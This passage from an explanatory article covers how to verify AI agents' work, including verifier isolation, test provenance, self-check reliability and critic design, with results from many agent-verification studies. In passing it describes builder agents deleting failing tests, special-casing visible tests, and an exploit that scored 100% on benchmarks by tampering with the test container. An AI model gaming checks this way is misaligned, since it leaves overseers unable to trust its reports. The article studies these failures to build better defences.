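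Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a model that judged only the final screenshot and with a script that a model wrote for each task. All three verifiers used Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives each verifier's accuracy and, in parentheses, the share of failed runs it wrongly accepted. Abstentions count as rejections except in the last column.

| Live environment | Screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA | VeriCUA when it reached a decision |
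|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% (15.4%) | 82.4% (16.9%) | 90.5% (7.7%) | 95.1%, on 82% of runs |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% (27.9%) | 75.9% (25.9%) | 79.5% (13.9%) | 88.7%, on 78% of runs |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% (24.8%) | 76.9% (21.7%) | 86.4% (5.4%) | 91.6%, on 70% of runs |

VeriCUA made fewer false acceptances everywhere, but on ScienceBoard it also accepted fewer of the successful runs, 60.0% compared with 72.5% for the generated script. High accuracy is also easy to achieve on ScienceBoard. The agents succeeded in only 23.7% of runs, so a verifier that rejected everything would have been 76.3% accurate, almost as accurate as the script.

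In an experiment on AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a decision on 45% of runs when it could inspect only the screen, and on 82% when it could also read files, databases and settings. The share of successful runs that it accepted rose from 57.6% to 87.9%, while it wrongly accepted 3 of 41 failed runs in both versions. So the added access mostly turned abstentions into correct decisions.

Checking stored data corrected both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. In one run, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. The two other verifiers accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage. In another run, the agent put songs in the right order, but the two other verifiers rejected its work. VeriCUA confirmed the order from the music player's database.

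On saved recordings, VeriCUA clearly outperformed a single call to the same Gemini model only on hard cases. Across 1,019 recordings with human labels, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time and the single call 87.0%. On the 284 hardest recordings, the figures were 70.4% and 57.0%. For recordings, a better model can do about as well as a more elaborate inspection. A single call to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, scored 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the hard cases.

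The live results also came from favourable conditions. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA had full administrator access to the phone and could read every data store that the benchmark's official checker used. Few owners would give a verifier that much access to a machine in daily use. In the first set of AndroidWorld runs, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated script.

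### Keeping the builder and verifier apart

Suppose the hotel's builder and verifier share a folder and a test database. The verifier might read the refund code just before the builder edits it, and so accept a version that no longer exists. If the verifier writes a probe that cancels a booking 47 hours before check-in, the builder might find the file and add a special case to make that probe pass. The probe might also leave a cancelled booking in the database, which makes one of the builder's tests fail even though the code is fine. The verifier might also test a web server that the builder started before its last edit, and so report on old code. If the verifier can edit the code as well, it may repair a fault without reporting it, and then nobody has checked the repair.

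Giving the verifier read-only access solves only part of this. *Models should verify each other*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, says it is a common misunderstanding that read-only access makes a recorded copy of the change unnecessary. Read-only access stops the verifier from altering the files, but the builder can still alter them during the review. The slides recommend that only the builder be allowed to write and that every round start from a recorded diff. This diff includes new files that the builder has not yet added to version control, which an ordinary diff would omit. However, the verifier also reads the repository's current files, which may no longer match the diff if the builder keeps working.

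A safer arrangement records the whole repository:

1. When the builder finishes, the harness saves a copy of the repository, including new files, and gives it an identifier. The verdict applies only to the version with that identifier.
2. The verifier can read this copy and the project's history but cannot change either.
3. The harness creates a separate sandbox from the same copy, with its own test database and its own running server.
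4. The sandbox has the same versions of outside libraries and tools as the builder had.
5. The verifier writes its probes in a temporary folder outside the workspace. The harness saves the commands and their outputs with the findings, then deletes the folder.

The fourth step matters because a mismatch, such as the verifier having a newer date library than the builder, can make a probe fail on sound code or pass on code that will break on the hotel's server. But the harness should install the libraries from the project's own list rather than copy the builder's machine. If the builder installed a library by hand and forgot to add it to the list, a copied machine would hide the omission, while a clean installation would fail just as the hotel's server would.

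Live state needs care because even an inspection can change it. Sun and colleagues save the phone's state when the agent finishes and run the verifier on that saved state, which takes about fifteen seconds to restore. They also record the application's data before the agent starts, so the verifier can tell what the agent changed. VeriCUA can use only a fixed list of reading commands, and the harness compares the stored data it reads before and after the inspection to check that nothing changed. It reads the clipboard last because reading it disturbs the screen.

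None of these studies measured how often a shared workspace spoils a review. The case for giving the verifier a separate workspace rests on the kinds of failure described above, and on how easy one is to set up when the harness can already create sandboxes.

### When the verifier cannot get access

Some conditions depend on things the owner should not or cannot put in a sandbox. The hotel refunds guests through a card company, and a verifier with the real password could send money to real people by mistake. A text-message service may charge for every message. The production database contains guests' names and addresses, which the owner may have no right to share. Trębacz said some context will always be missing, often including the full environment, so a reviewer has to make "calculated guesses".

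Substitutes can narrow the gap. A fake version of the card service can record the refund request, so the verifier can check that the page requests the right amount 49 hours before check-in and nothing at 47 hours. This does not show that the real service will accept the request. An anonymised copy of the database can show that the page works on typical bookings, but it may lack unusual records that cause errors, such as bookings from an older system with no check-out time.

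The verifier should then mark whatever it could not check as "not verified". If it accepts the page without comment, the owner cannot distinguish a refund that worked from one that nobody tried. A rejection would also be misleading, because the builder would look for a fault the verifier never found, and the builder cannot fix a missing password. If every other mandatory condition holds, the overall verdict is "cannot tell". If another mandatory condition has failed, the verifier should reject the work, since the builder already has something to repair.

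When VeriCUA cannot resolve a case on a live machine, it abstains, and the researchers count that as a failure. This makes sense when selecting successful runs to train another model, because discarding a good run does little harm. On a saved recording, VeriCUA instead falls back on a judgement that a model made before the detailed inspection began, which happened for 23% of the recorded web tasks in one benchmark. The individual requirements remain marked as unknown, but the final verdict is still success or failure, so an owner who read only the verdict would not know that it rested on the earlier judgement.

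A verifier could also abuse "cannot tell" to avoid difficult work. With access only to the screen, VeriCUA left 55% of phone runs undecided. More access was the better remedy there, because forcing a verdict would have turned the abstentions into guesses. The harness can discourage needless abstentions by requiring the verifier to name the condition it could not judge, the access it lacked, what it checked and what would settle the question. For the hotel, the verifier might report that the page requests the correct refund but that nobody has tested it with the real card service. The owner can test it by booking a room with her own card, cancelling and checking whether the money comes back.

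## Deciding which tests count as evidence

A verifier can conclude little from a report that all tests pass unless it knows who wrote the tests and when. Tests for the hotel's cancellation page could come from four sources.

| Source | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The repository's existing suite | The change did not break behaviour that earlier developers thought to test | Anything about cancellation, since the page did not exist when they wrote the tests |
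| Tests the builder wrote | The code does what the builder meant it to do | A condition that the builder misunderstood |
| Hidden tests written before the work | The code handles cases chosen by someone who had not seen it | Cases that the test's author did not foresee |
| Probes the verifier writes afterwards | The code withstood an attempt to break it where it looked weak | Faults in places the verifier did not suspect, or where it adopted the builder's reading of the condition |

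The harness should run the existing test suite as it stood before the builder started, because a builder can edit or delete a failing test. It should also count how many tests actually ran. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models write checks, dropped 35 tasks taken from another benchmark because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

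### When the builder's test repeats its mistake

The owner's fourth condition sets the refund deadline 48 hours before the noon check-in. Suppose the builder's refund code uses only the date of arrival, which the programming language treats as midnight. For a guest who arrives on Friday, the code sets the deadline at the start of Wednesday, twelve hours too early, so the guest has to give 60 hours' notice.

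The builder's test passes even though the code is wrong, because both count the 48 hours from midnight, which is not what the owner intended. The test books a Friday stay, subtracts 48 hours from the arrival date, then cancels one booking a minute before that moment and another a minute after. The first guest gets a full refund and the second gets nothing. Testing a hundred more arrival dates the same way would not reveal the fault.

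The existing suite also passes. A hidden test could catch the fault if the owner had written down an example beforehand, such as a guest arriving on Friday who cancels at nine on Wednesday morning and gets a full refund. A probe could also catch it if the verifier itself calculates the deadline by counting back from Friday noon instead of calling the builder's function.

### How much a passed self-check is worth

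Agents rarely skip checking their own work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on ten models through 89 command-line tasks, three times each. The harness's basic instructions did not tell the agents to verify anything, but the agents checked their work in 99.53% of the runs that produced a complete solution. To compare the outcome of an agent's first check with whether its solution was right, the researchers located the first point in each run at which the agent had a complete solution, repeated its commands up to that point in a clean environment, and ran the benchmark's official tests on the result.

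Those checks caught 61.43% of the wrong solutions. When a check exposed an error, the solution really was wrong 92.65% of the time. When a check found no error, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time, so nearly half of the passed self-checks were wrong. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions caught | Passed checks where the solution was right | Caught errors repaired |
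|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% |

The weakest model caught the largest share of its own errors, but the solutions it passed were the least likely to be correct because so few of its solutions were right in the first place. The stronger models made fewer errors but missed about half of them when checking their work. A verifier that accepts "I tested it and it works" therefore takes a substantial risk even with a strong builder, and a greater one with a weak builder.

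The study's scoring is somewhat harsh on the agents, because a check counted as passed even if it was very narrow, such as confirming that a file exists. Three models also did the labelling, and only 74% of runs had exact agreement among all three on where the first complete solution appeared. Checking was still useful to the agents themselves. Average accuracy rose from 32% to 57% between the first complete solution and the end of the run.

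Luo and colleagues then trained three smaller models to check solutions better. Each student model worked until it had a complete solution, and a stronger model then took over the same session to check and repair it. The researchers kept the sessions that ended in a correct solution and trained the student only on the stronger model's part. This raised the students' success on the command-line tasks by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points and changed their success on a separate set of coding tasks by between −2.20 and +4.27 points. Training on sessions that the stronger model had done from start to finish raised success on the command-line tasks by only 1.12 to 8.61 points and lowered it on the coding tasks by 6.40 to 25.87 points.

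The likely reason is that a student needs to practise on its own kind of mistakes. In a follow-up, the smallest student reached 33.33% success when training began from its own solutions and 29.21% when it began from the stronger model's. But better checking explains only part of the improvement, because the students' first solutions also became more accurate, by an average of 5.50 points.

### Checks written from the task alone

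A verifier that writes its tests without looking at the builder's work cannot copy the builder's assumptions but can still make its own. Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks and asked each model to write a program that accepts or rejects any solution. They ran these programs on 4,993 solutions that the models had never seen, including the reference solution for each task, valid alternatives, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

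The programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. Missing verdicts count as mistakes in both ranges. GPT-6 Astra had the best combined score in the main comparison. Even so, its programs failed to accept about a third of the valid solutions, and failed to reject about one in twenty invalid ones. The averages over all 19 models depend heavily on the kind of task:

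| What the check judges | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Which software functions an agent called, and with what values | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| The agent's actions and their effect on stored data | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| A change to code | 40.2% | 90.6% |

For code, false rejection is the main danger. In detailed records for nine of the models, 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task, right or wrong. Such programs can look excellent when tested only on bad solutions. On the tasks involving stored data, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the deliberate attacks, but they also accepted only 23.0% of valid solutions.

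The models could test their programs on sample solutions before submitting them, but this often didn't help. In one Django task, a program rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`, though nothing in the task forbade such an edit and the reference fix made one. The model had seen a sample fix pass, but that fix edited a different file. In a banking task, the program's list of permitted operations omitted a harmless query, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The model never saw a correct solution pass because it had used up its allowance for running code. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

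These results look inconsistent with the self-check study, where agents passed 90.25% of their own correct solutions, although the tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. A plausible explanation is that an agent's check suits the form of its own solution, and another agent's correct solution may take a form that the check's author never considered. If so, a failed check is weaker evidence against another agent's work than the 92.65% figure suggests. Before reporting a defect, the verifier should find the acceptance criterion that the failed check is based on.

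The harness also affects which solutions the checks accept. *Veritas* compared seven ordinary harnesses with its own, which adds a list of available evidence, a library of domain rules and nine principles for writing checks. All eight ran the same model. On 33 command-line tasks, the *Veritas* checks accepted 45% of the reference solutions, compared with 30% to 42% for the ordinary harnesses. They still rejected or gave no verdict on more than half of the reference solutions, but they rejected 97% of the cases where nobody had done any work and 89% of incomplete or damaged solutions.

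Across four benchmarks, its verdicts agreed with the official verdicts more closely than the strongest rival's did. The lead was 0.03 to 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But two runs of one rival harness differed by 0.083, so some of that lead may be luck. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's harness did better on all three benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

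### Working out the expected result independently

To test the refund deadline, the verifier must find the correct deadline for at least one booking without using the builder's arithmetic. If the rule is simple, it can work out an easy case directly from the condition. For example, if the deadline is two days before a booking at noon on Friday, the test can use noon on Wednesday as a fixed expected value.

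When an answer is hard to compute, the verifier can sometimes choose the answer first and construct an input to match. One task in *Veritas* required a program that finds damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals sent between twelve sensors. The agent writing the check had no recordings of damaged plates. An ordinary harness produced a check that only confirmed the program returned some point on the plate, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre. The *Veritas* check picked three points and, for each one, altered the signals on every path that passed close to it, as damage there would. Because the location of the simulated damage was known, the check could require an answer within 3 cm of it. It accepted all four correct programs it was given and rejected the placeholder.

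A verifier can also test a relation that must hold whatever method is used. For example, the refund plus the amount the hotel keeps must equal what the guest paid. This test cannot establish that the refund is right, but it catches some faults without anyone calculating the correct figure. A verifier can also run the required operation in a sandbox. In a shopping task that Yin and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the requested exchange and used the resulting data as the standard for its check, which accepted all nine valid solutions. In a different harness, the same model never completed the exchange, and its check accepted none of them.

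Existing data is a risky source of rules. In an airline task in *Veritas*, a check had to establish how many free bags a customer could take on a basic-economy ticket. Claude Code looked through the stored reservations, found no bags on any basic-economy booking and concluded that the allowance was zero. But the airline's policy gave this customer one free bag. The reservations recorded what earlier travellers had booked, not what the policy allowed them.

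Fixed values can also go out of date when a check is reused. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had two DeepSeek models write checks for 48 web tasks, then changed the starting data so that the same instruction required a different result. After the change, 82 of one model's 96 checks and 79 of the other's were correct on every case. One instruction required a record to keep its initial status, which was "Active" when the model wrote the check, and the model put that word into the program. When the record started as "Dormant", the check rejected the correct outcome and accepted an unwanted change to "Active". A fixed answer is safe if the test creates its own booking, but a check on live data should read the starting values every time.

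Such errors appear to affect the work an agent delivers. In a second experiment, checks of this kind decided whether an agent could deliver its work, from two saved points in each run. When a check had judged all its test cases correctly, the agent delivered correct work from both points in 32 of 33 cases. When the check had made any mistake, the agent did so in only 1 of 11. Hard tasks may cause both bad checks and bad work, so the checks may not account for the whole difference.

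### The weakest comparison that still works

Once the verifier knows the expected result, it must decide how closely the builder's output has to match it. Under the principles in *Veritas*, the agent should use the weakest comparison that still separates correct solutions from wrong ones, and should ask of each check, "would a correct candidate written in a different but equivalent way pass this assertion?"

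The hotel's refund should match the correct amount to the cent, because the owner's condition determines it exactly. A check that the refund is above zero would be too weak, since it would pass a page that refunds one cent. The confirmation message needs a much looser check. "We have cancelled your stay" is as good as "Your booking is cancelled", so a test that requires one exact wording would reject correct work. The tests should ignore the order in which the page lists past bookings unless the owner asked for a particular order.

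The nine principles seem to help on some tasks. When the researchers removed all nine, agreement with the official verdicts on customer-service tasks fell from 0.787 to 0.250, because the agent wrote more conditions and rejected more correct work. On code tasks, agreement fell by only 0.032. The experiment didn't test the weakest-comparison rule separately.

Loose comparisons can let wrong answers pass. In one task, the builder had to predict certain positions in six protein sequences. Checks from two companies' harnesses required an exact match to a guessed answer, so they rejected the reference solution. The *Veritas* checks tested only the format and whether each position held the right kind of amino acid. They accepted the reference solution and rejected all six bad ones, but every bad one had a missing or damaged answer file. A wrong prediction in the right format could have passed.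 When only such a weak comparison is available, the verifier should record that the format is right and return "cannot tell" on the prediction itself.

### When the tests themselves are wrong

Hidden tests written by experts have many of the same faults. According to *Veritas*, 93 developers went through 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench and judged that in 61.1% of them the tests might fail a correct solution. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks in all. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. A year later, researchers found that 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches. SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, two other benchmarks for agents, later went through similar rounds of outside audits and repairs.

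The *Veritas* researchers also tested the official checks on solutions that they knew to be right or wrong. Some faults made the checks too strict, but most made them too lenient. In one set of 106 coding tasks, the checks for 36 still gave full marks to the official fix after the researchers removed a block of its changes. A check on a medical statistics task passed a solution that replaced the survival times with random numbers. Model judges could be faulty too. One benchmark's model judge gave different verdicts on 72 of 500 tasks when it received exactly the same input twice.

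Even good tests give unreliable evidence if the builder can tamper with the software that runs them or reports their results. One exploit scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the official programs ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and relied on the output. The harness should therefore give the verifier its own sandbox and use a program outside that sandbox to decide which tests passed.

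There is a reasonable case for letting tests settle the matter anyway, because a test gives a definite result, while a model allowed to overrule it may reason its way to accepting bad work. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, official test results cut GPT-4.1's mistakes from many to none. But those tests also determined which verdicts counted as correct, so the experiment could not reveal any fault in them.

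The verifier should treat a failed test as a reason to reject unless it can name what the test demands and show that no acceptance criterion requires it. If it can, it should report the test as suspect and let the owner decide. The builder may point out a bad test, but it has an interest in finding one. A pass needs the same scrutiny, because a suite with no test for refunds will pass no matter how the page handles them.

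### Hiding tests or showing them

If the builder can see a test, it can write code that passes it and does little else. A builder that sees the Wednesday-morning example might add a rule for that one booking and leave the deadline at midnight. Even an honest builder may stop working once the visible tests pass. Hiding the tests protects against both problems, so the results remain useful evidence of how the code handles cases the builder did not prepare for.

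A hidden test gives the builder no help while it works, and may enforce a requirement that nobody stated. If the test looks for a button labelled "Cancel booking" and the builder labels it "Cancel my stay", the builder fails even though it had no way to know which label was required. Showing it the tests would at least let it see the requirement and object. Many SWE-bench tests could reject valid solutions, which suggests that this problem is common.

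Telling the builder only that it failed may not be enough. In Ning and colleagues' second experiment, the checks showed the agent only that its work was not accepted. Agents delivered correct work more often when they instead received two neutral requests to finish the job while preserving what they had already done.

*Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise to create training sessions for coding agents. Before each follow-up round, one model writes tests for the new requirements. If a test fails, another model, playing the user, turns the failure into a complaint that a real user could make. In the hotel example, this might be, "I cancelled on Wednesday morning for a Friday stay and got nothing back." The builder learns what went wrong but never sees the test code or the error output. Of the 3,079 sessions that the researchers kept, 69.6% included a failure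 that the builder later repaired. The researchers selected which sessions to keep, so this is not a success rate. They also did not compare the method with showing the builder the tests.

Without a direct comparison, the safest choice is to show the builder every requirement and hide only the particular cases. The builder gets the acceptance criteria, the existing tests and perhaps one worked example of the refund deadline. The harness withholds tests that use other dates, prices and times of day, and each hidden test must check a criterion the builder has seen. Every complaint reveals a little about the hidden tests, so after several rounds the builder may have fitted its work to them too. The harness should therefore save a few cases for a final check and report nothing about them until the builder has finished.

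## Deciding whether the verifier sees the builder's reasoning

While working on the refund page, the hotel's builder might write, "The booking stores an arrival date, so I'll count 48 hours back from that." This is the mistake from the refund example, because the owner meant 48 hours before noon. A verifier that reads this explanation may accept it and check only that the code counts back from the date. Or it may notice that the owner never mentioned that starting point, and try a cancellation on Wednesday morning. The harness has to pass on or withhold the trajectory without knowing which will happen.

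### The case for withholding it

The lecture slides from UT Austin recommend a fresh, read-only review by a different model that receives only the change and the current code. They argue that a diagnosis anchors whoever starts from it, so a second look tends to confirm the first. They list "sharing the builder's diagnosis helps the reviewer check the fix faster" as a common misunderstanding, and one of the poorer options in their class poll is to give the reviewer the full transcript and ask whether it agrees with the diagnosis. The slides give no measurements.

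Some of the research behind this view is limited. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier pilot with three stages: a worker, a verifier and a director. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and simply agreed with them. This was a pilot described in Song's own report, which has not been peer reviewed.

A more careful test gave a weaker result than its author first claimed. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under different conditions. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. A fresh session that saw only the finished piece scored 28.6%, and a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only a second review in the original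 conversation did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over every alternative. Song withdrew most of that claim after finding that it came from the first of three runs, and after discarding one run whose records could not be trusted. So a fresh context looks better than asking the builder to review repeatedly, but this experiment does not establish that it beats asking it once.

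Song also cites a finding by Tsui that may explain why a fresh start could help. Language models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when given them as outside input. The average rate of such failures across 14 models was 64.5%. A fresh verifier would avoid this problem even if it later read the builder's account, as long as it treated the work as somebody else's.

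### The case for showing it

The builder's account records what it assumed, tried and claims to have checked, most of which is missing from the diff. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cattrs, a Python library that turns plain data such as dictionaries into typed objects. Developers can customise the conversion by registering a hook, a function that cattrs must call whenever it builds an object of a certain type.

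1. The request was to add "partial structuring". If some fields of an object cannot be converted, the library should keep the valid ones and report the errors.
2. The builder, GPT-5.5, wrote during its work that it would add a separate conversion path beside the existing one. It said that the new path could still pass fields to the registered hooks, so developers' custom behaviour would survive.
3. The reviewer read that message and turned it into a question: does the new path really call the hooks?
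4. To find out, it registered a hook for a small type called `Inner`. The hook ignored its input and always returned an object containing 999.
5. It gave the existing method the text "1" and got 999 back, so that method called the hook.
6. It gave the new method the same input and got 1. The new path had converted the text directly and skipped the hook.

The number 1 looks like a correct conversion of the text "1", so an ordinary test would probably have passed. The reviewer learned where to look from the builder's message and got the evidence from the probe.

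Failed attempts can be useful in the same way. In another task, the builder added a setting to FastAPI, a framework for web services, that could be on, off or unspecified. If an inner setting was unspecified, the outer one was supposed to take effect. The trajectory showed that a test of which setting took precedence had failed, and that the builder had then made a repair, after which 11 tests passed. This led the reviewer to try nesting one group of routes inside another, leaving the setting unspecified for the inner group and turning it on for the outer one. The service refused the reviewer's request because the code had stored "unspecified" as "off". A reviewer who saw only the final diff would not have known that the builder had already had trouble with precedence.

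Luo and colleagues chose both cases to illustrate their method, so the cases show how an account can help but not how often it does.

### Self-checking compared with a separate critic

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* is the largest comparison of these set-ups. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 ways of organising verification with seven builders: two Qwen models, two DeepSeek models, GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, and from SWE-bench Verified. Without any added verification, the builders solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

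The designs fall into four groups. The harness can tell the builder at the start to test its work, remind it during the work, send it back when it tries to finish, or have a separate model, called the critic, check the work. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less than a quarter as much per token as the two Qwen builders. It started with a fresh context and could run its own checks in the builder's live sandbox, but had no permission to change the work. If it objected, the builder received its findings and revised once, and the harness accepted the result without another review.

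| What the harness does | Designs | Average gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Average gain on SWE-bench (points) | Cost relative to no added verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives instructions at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Sends reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Makes the builder check again at completion | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times for designs that reject the work |
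| Uses a separate critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

The best critic beat the best self-check by 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench but by only 0.4 on SWE-bench, so its main advantage on SWE-bench was lower cost. A critic ends the run when it approves the work. A completion check reopens all work that reaches it, even work that was already right, and the builder is usually the more expensive model.

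In the strongest self-checks, the harness told the builder that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had run. Builders typically took another 12 to 19 steps after one version of this message, and changed files in 86% to 96% of the runs where it appeared. On SWE-bench, this bare rejection did almost as well as a critic, which suggests that some of a critic's benefit comes from making the builder continue, regardless of what the critic finds.

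Both approaches succeeded on one Terminal-Bench task. MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. Its pattern worked only when the date came after the address. In the run without added verification, it tested the pattern, declared success and failed the task. In a second run, the false rejection led it to test more widely and find the problem itself. In a third, the critic tried a line with the date first and reported the missed match.

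In another case, a separate critic found a bug that the builder's own checks had missed. The builder, Qwen3.7-Max, had translated an old COBOL program into Python. The critic tried a transfer that took an account below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original format had no room for, so the record became one character too long. The builder reproduced the difference and fixed it.

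Self-checking can also damage finished work. Kimi-K2.7-Code completed a task to set up a server that publishes two versions of a website. When prompted to run everything again, it added test text to the published pages, left it there and failed the task. A critic that runs its tests outside the builder's sandbox avoids that risk, but Zhang and colleagues' critics shared the sandbox and were only instructed not to alter the work. Correct findings can also come too late to help. On one task, the critic correctly diagnosed a fault in how GLM-5.2's program cleaned up after cancelled jobs, but the builder ran out of time before repairing it.

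### The four critics

Zhang and colleagues' four critics differed in what information they received and how they drew up their checks. All four received the task, the builder's changes and access to the sandbox, and two also received the builder's reasoning, messages and actions. Two critics based their checks on the task alone ("task-first"), while the other two also wrote checks to disprove the builder's claims ("claim-guided"). The table shows average gains, with the share of tasks solved in parentheses.

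| Critic | Builder's work that it sees | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-first | Changes | +6.9 (62.0%) | +6.6 (77.5%) |
| Task-first | Changes and trajectory | +9.5 (64.6%) | +3.9 (74.9%) |
| Claim-guided | Changes | +5.9 (62.7%) | +5.1 (76.0%) |
| Claim-guided | Changes and trajectory | +8.4 (63.5%) | +6.1 (77.0%) |

Giving a task-first critic the trajectory added 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and subtracted 2.7 on SWE-bench. The trajectory seems to have helped a claim-guided critic on both. But on Terminal-Bench, the claim-guided critic without the trajectory was compared with a higher baseline, 56.8% instead of 55.1%, and the trajectory raised the share of tasks solved by only 0.8 points.

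These differences are small and come from few tasks. The Terminal-Bench set had 31 tasks and the SWE-bench set began with 30, with three attempts planned per task for each combination of builder and design. Judging by the steps between the published scores, each combination had about 75 to 87 runs. One point in the seven-builder average is therefore about six runs, so the trajectory's lead on Terminal-Bench and its deficit on SWE-bench are each about 15 or 16 runs out of roughly 600. Because those runs repeat the same tasks, a handful of unusual tasks could change the result.

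However, the results were fairly consistent across builders within each benchmark. With a task-first critic, four builders did better on Terminal-Bench when the critic saw the trajectory, two did the same and one did worse. On SWE-bench, six did worse and one did better. This makes chance a less plausible explanation, but it doesn't identify a cause.

Zhang and colleagues also created VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks with a visible or interactive result, such as a game, a spreadsheet or a simulated piece of cloth. In blind comparisons, human raters judged each checked result against one that the same builder had made without added verification. Net preference is the share of comparisons that the checked version won minus the share it lost. All the critics in these comparisons were claim-guided.

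| What the critic sees and does | Net preference, all seven builders | Average without Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | +21.2 | about +11 |
| Changes, and must look at the result | +23.8 | about +13 |
| Changes and trajectory | +13.2 | about +4 |
| Changes and trajectory, and must look at the result | +21.6 | about +10 |

One builder, Qwen3.8-Max, accounts for much of the gain, with net preferences between +71.1 and +92.0. The gains are much smaller in the last column, which excludes it, but each critic that saw only the changes still did better than its counterpart with the trajectory. Requiring the critic to look at the result helped most when it also had the trajectory. Perhaps a critic with a long written account of a game is more inclined to judge the account, and the requirement makes it examine the game itself.

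Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes by default, partly because adding the trajectory raised the critic's own cost by 29% to 43% on the two coding benchmarks. This default is sensible for controlling cost, but the accuracy results for code are too mixed to support withholding the trajectory everywhere.

### What reviewers found with the trajectory

Luo and colleagues instead measured the reviewers' recall on a list of known problems. Three builders (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each attempted 113 programming tasks, which gave 339 implementations with their trajectories. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed all of them in two harnesses, making six combinations of builder and review harness.

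To obtain the list, the researchers had a model compare each implementation with a reference solution that neither builder nor reviewer could see. The model wrote 882 comments, one for each difference that a reviewer might reasonably object to. In a trial on 100 real pull requests, the same method recovered about 81% of the comments that human reviewers had made. Because a reference solution is only one valid design, some of the 882 comments may describe harmless differences. Only 51 of them explained why an implementation failed the official tests.

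The researchers compared six ways of reviewing. In every one, the reviewer could inspect the diff and the repository.

| What the reviewer also gets | Recall, all comments | Recall, comments that explain a failure | Typical cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ("diff only") | 23.03% | 22.90% | $0.36 to $0.56 |
| The full trajectory | 25.87% | not reported | not reported |
| The user's and builder's messages, without commands or outputs | 29.03% | 30.81% | $0.45 to $0.60 |
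| The full trajectory, from which it first picks useful evidence | 27.83% | 31.65% | $0.60 to $0.91 |
| An "evidence-linked map" made from the trajectory | 30.35% | 40.40% | $1.13 to $2.06 |
| The full trajectory, consulted after the code | 27.08% | 32.49% | $0.71 to $1.06 |

The evidence-linked map is a list of facts and questions that the reviewing system prepares before it looks at the code. Each item cites its source event in the trajectory and separates what happened from what the builder thought. A priority question also names a place in the code, a case that might break it and a check to run. The reviewer then works through these items with at most ten probes, and makes a separate pass over the code for problems not covered by the map.

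Simply giving the reviewer the full trajectory helped in only four of the six combinations. In the other two, both reviews of GPT-5.6 Sol's code, recall fell by one or two comments out of 185. The builder and reviewer were the same model in both cases, so the reviewer may have found the builder's reasoning too familiar to question. But that builder's code also had far fewer listed problems, and a difference of one or two comments is very weak evidence.

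Reviewers with the full trajectory read only about 10% of its text. Most of a trajectory is command output and code that the builder later replaced, so the useful message about the hooks in cattrs might be among hundreds of pages that no reviewer opens. Giving reviewers the full record therefore doesn't ensure that they use it, and methods that shortened the record or told reviewers what to look for in it produced better results.

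Some of the improvement from 23.03% to 30.35% may come from the task description alone. The diff-only reviewer did not receive it, while every reviewer given some form of the trajectory could find it there, and omissions are hard to notice without it. The messages-only result is especially hard to interpret because that version puts the task description at the top of a short record, where the reviewer is almost certain to read it.

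Luo and colleagues point out that 98.6% of the questions in their maps cite a command or its output. This shows that the maps were based on the builder's work as well as the request, but not how many defects the reviewer would have found with only the request and the diff, because that comparison is missing.

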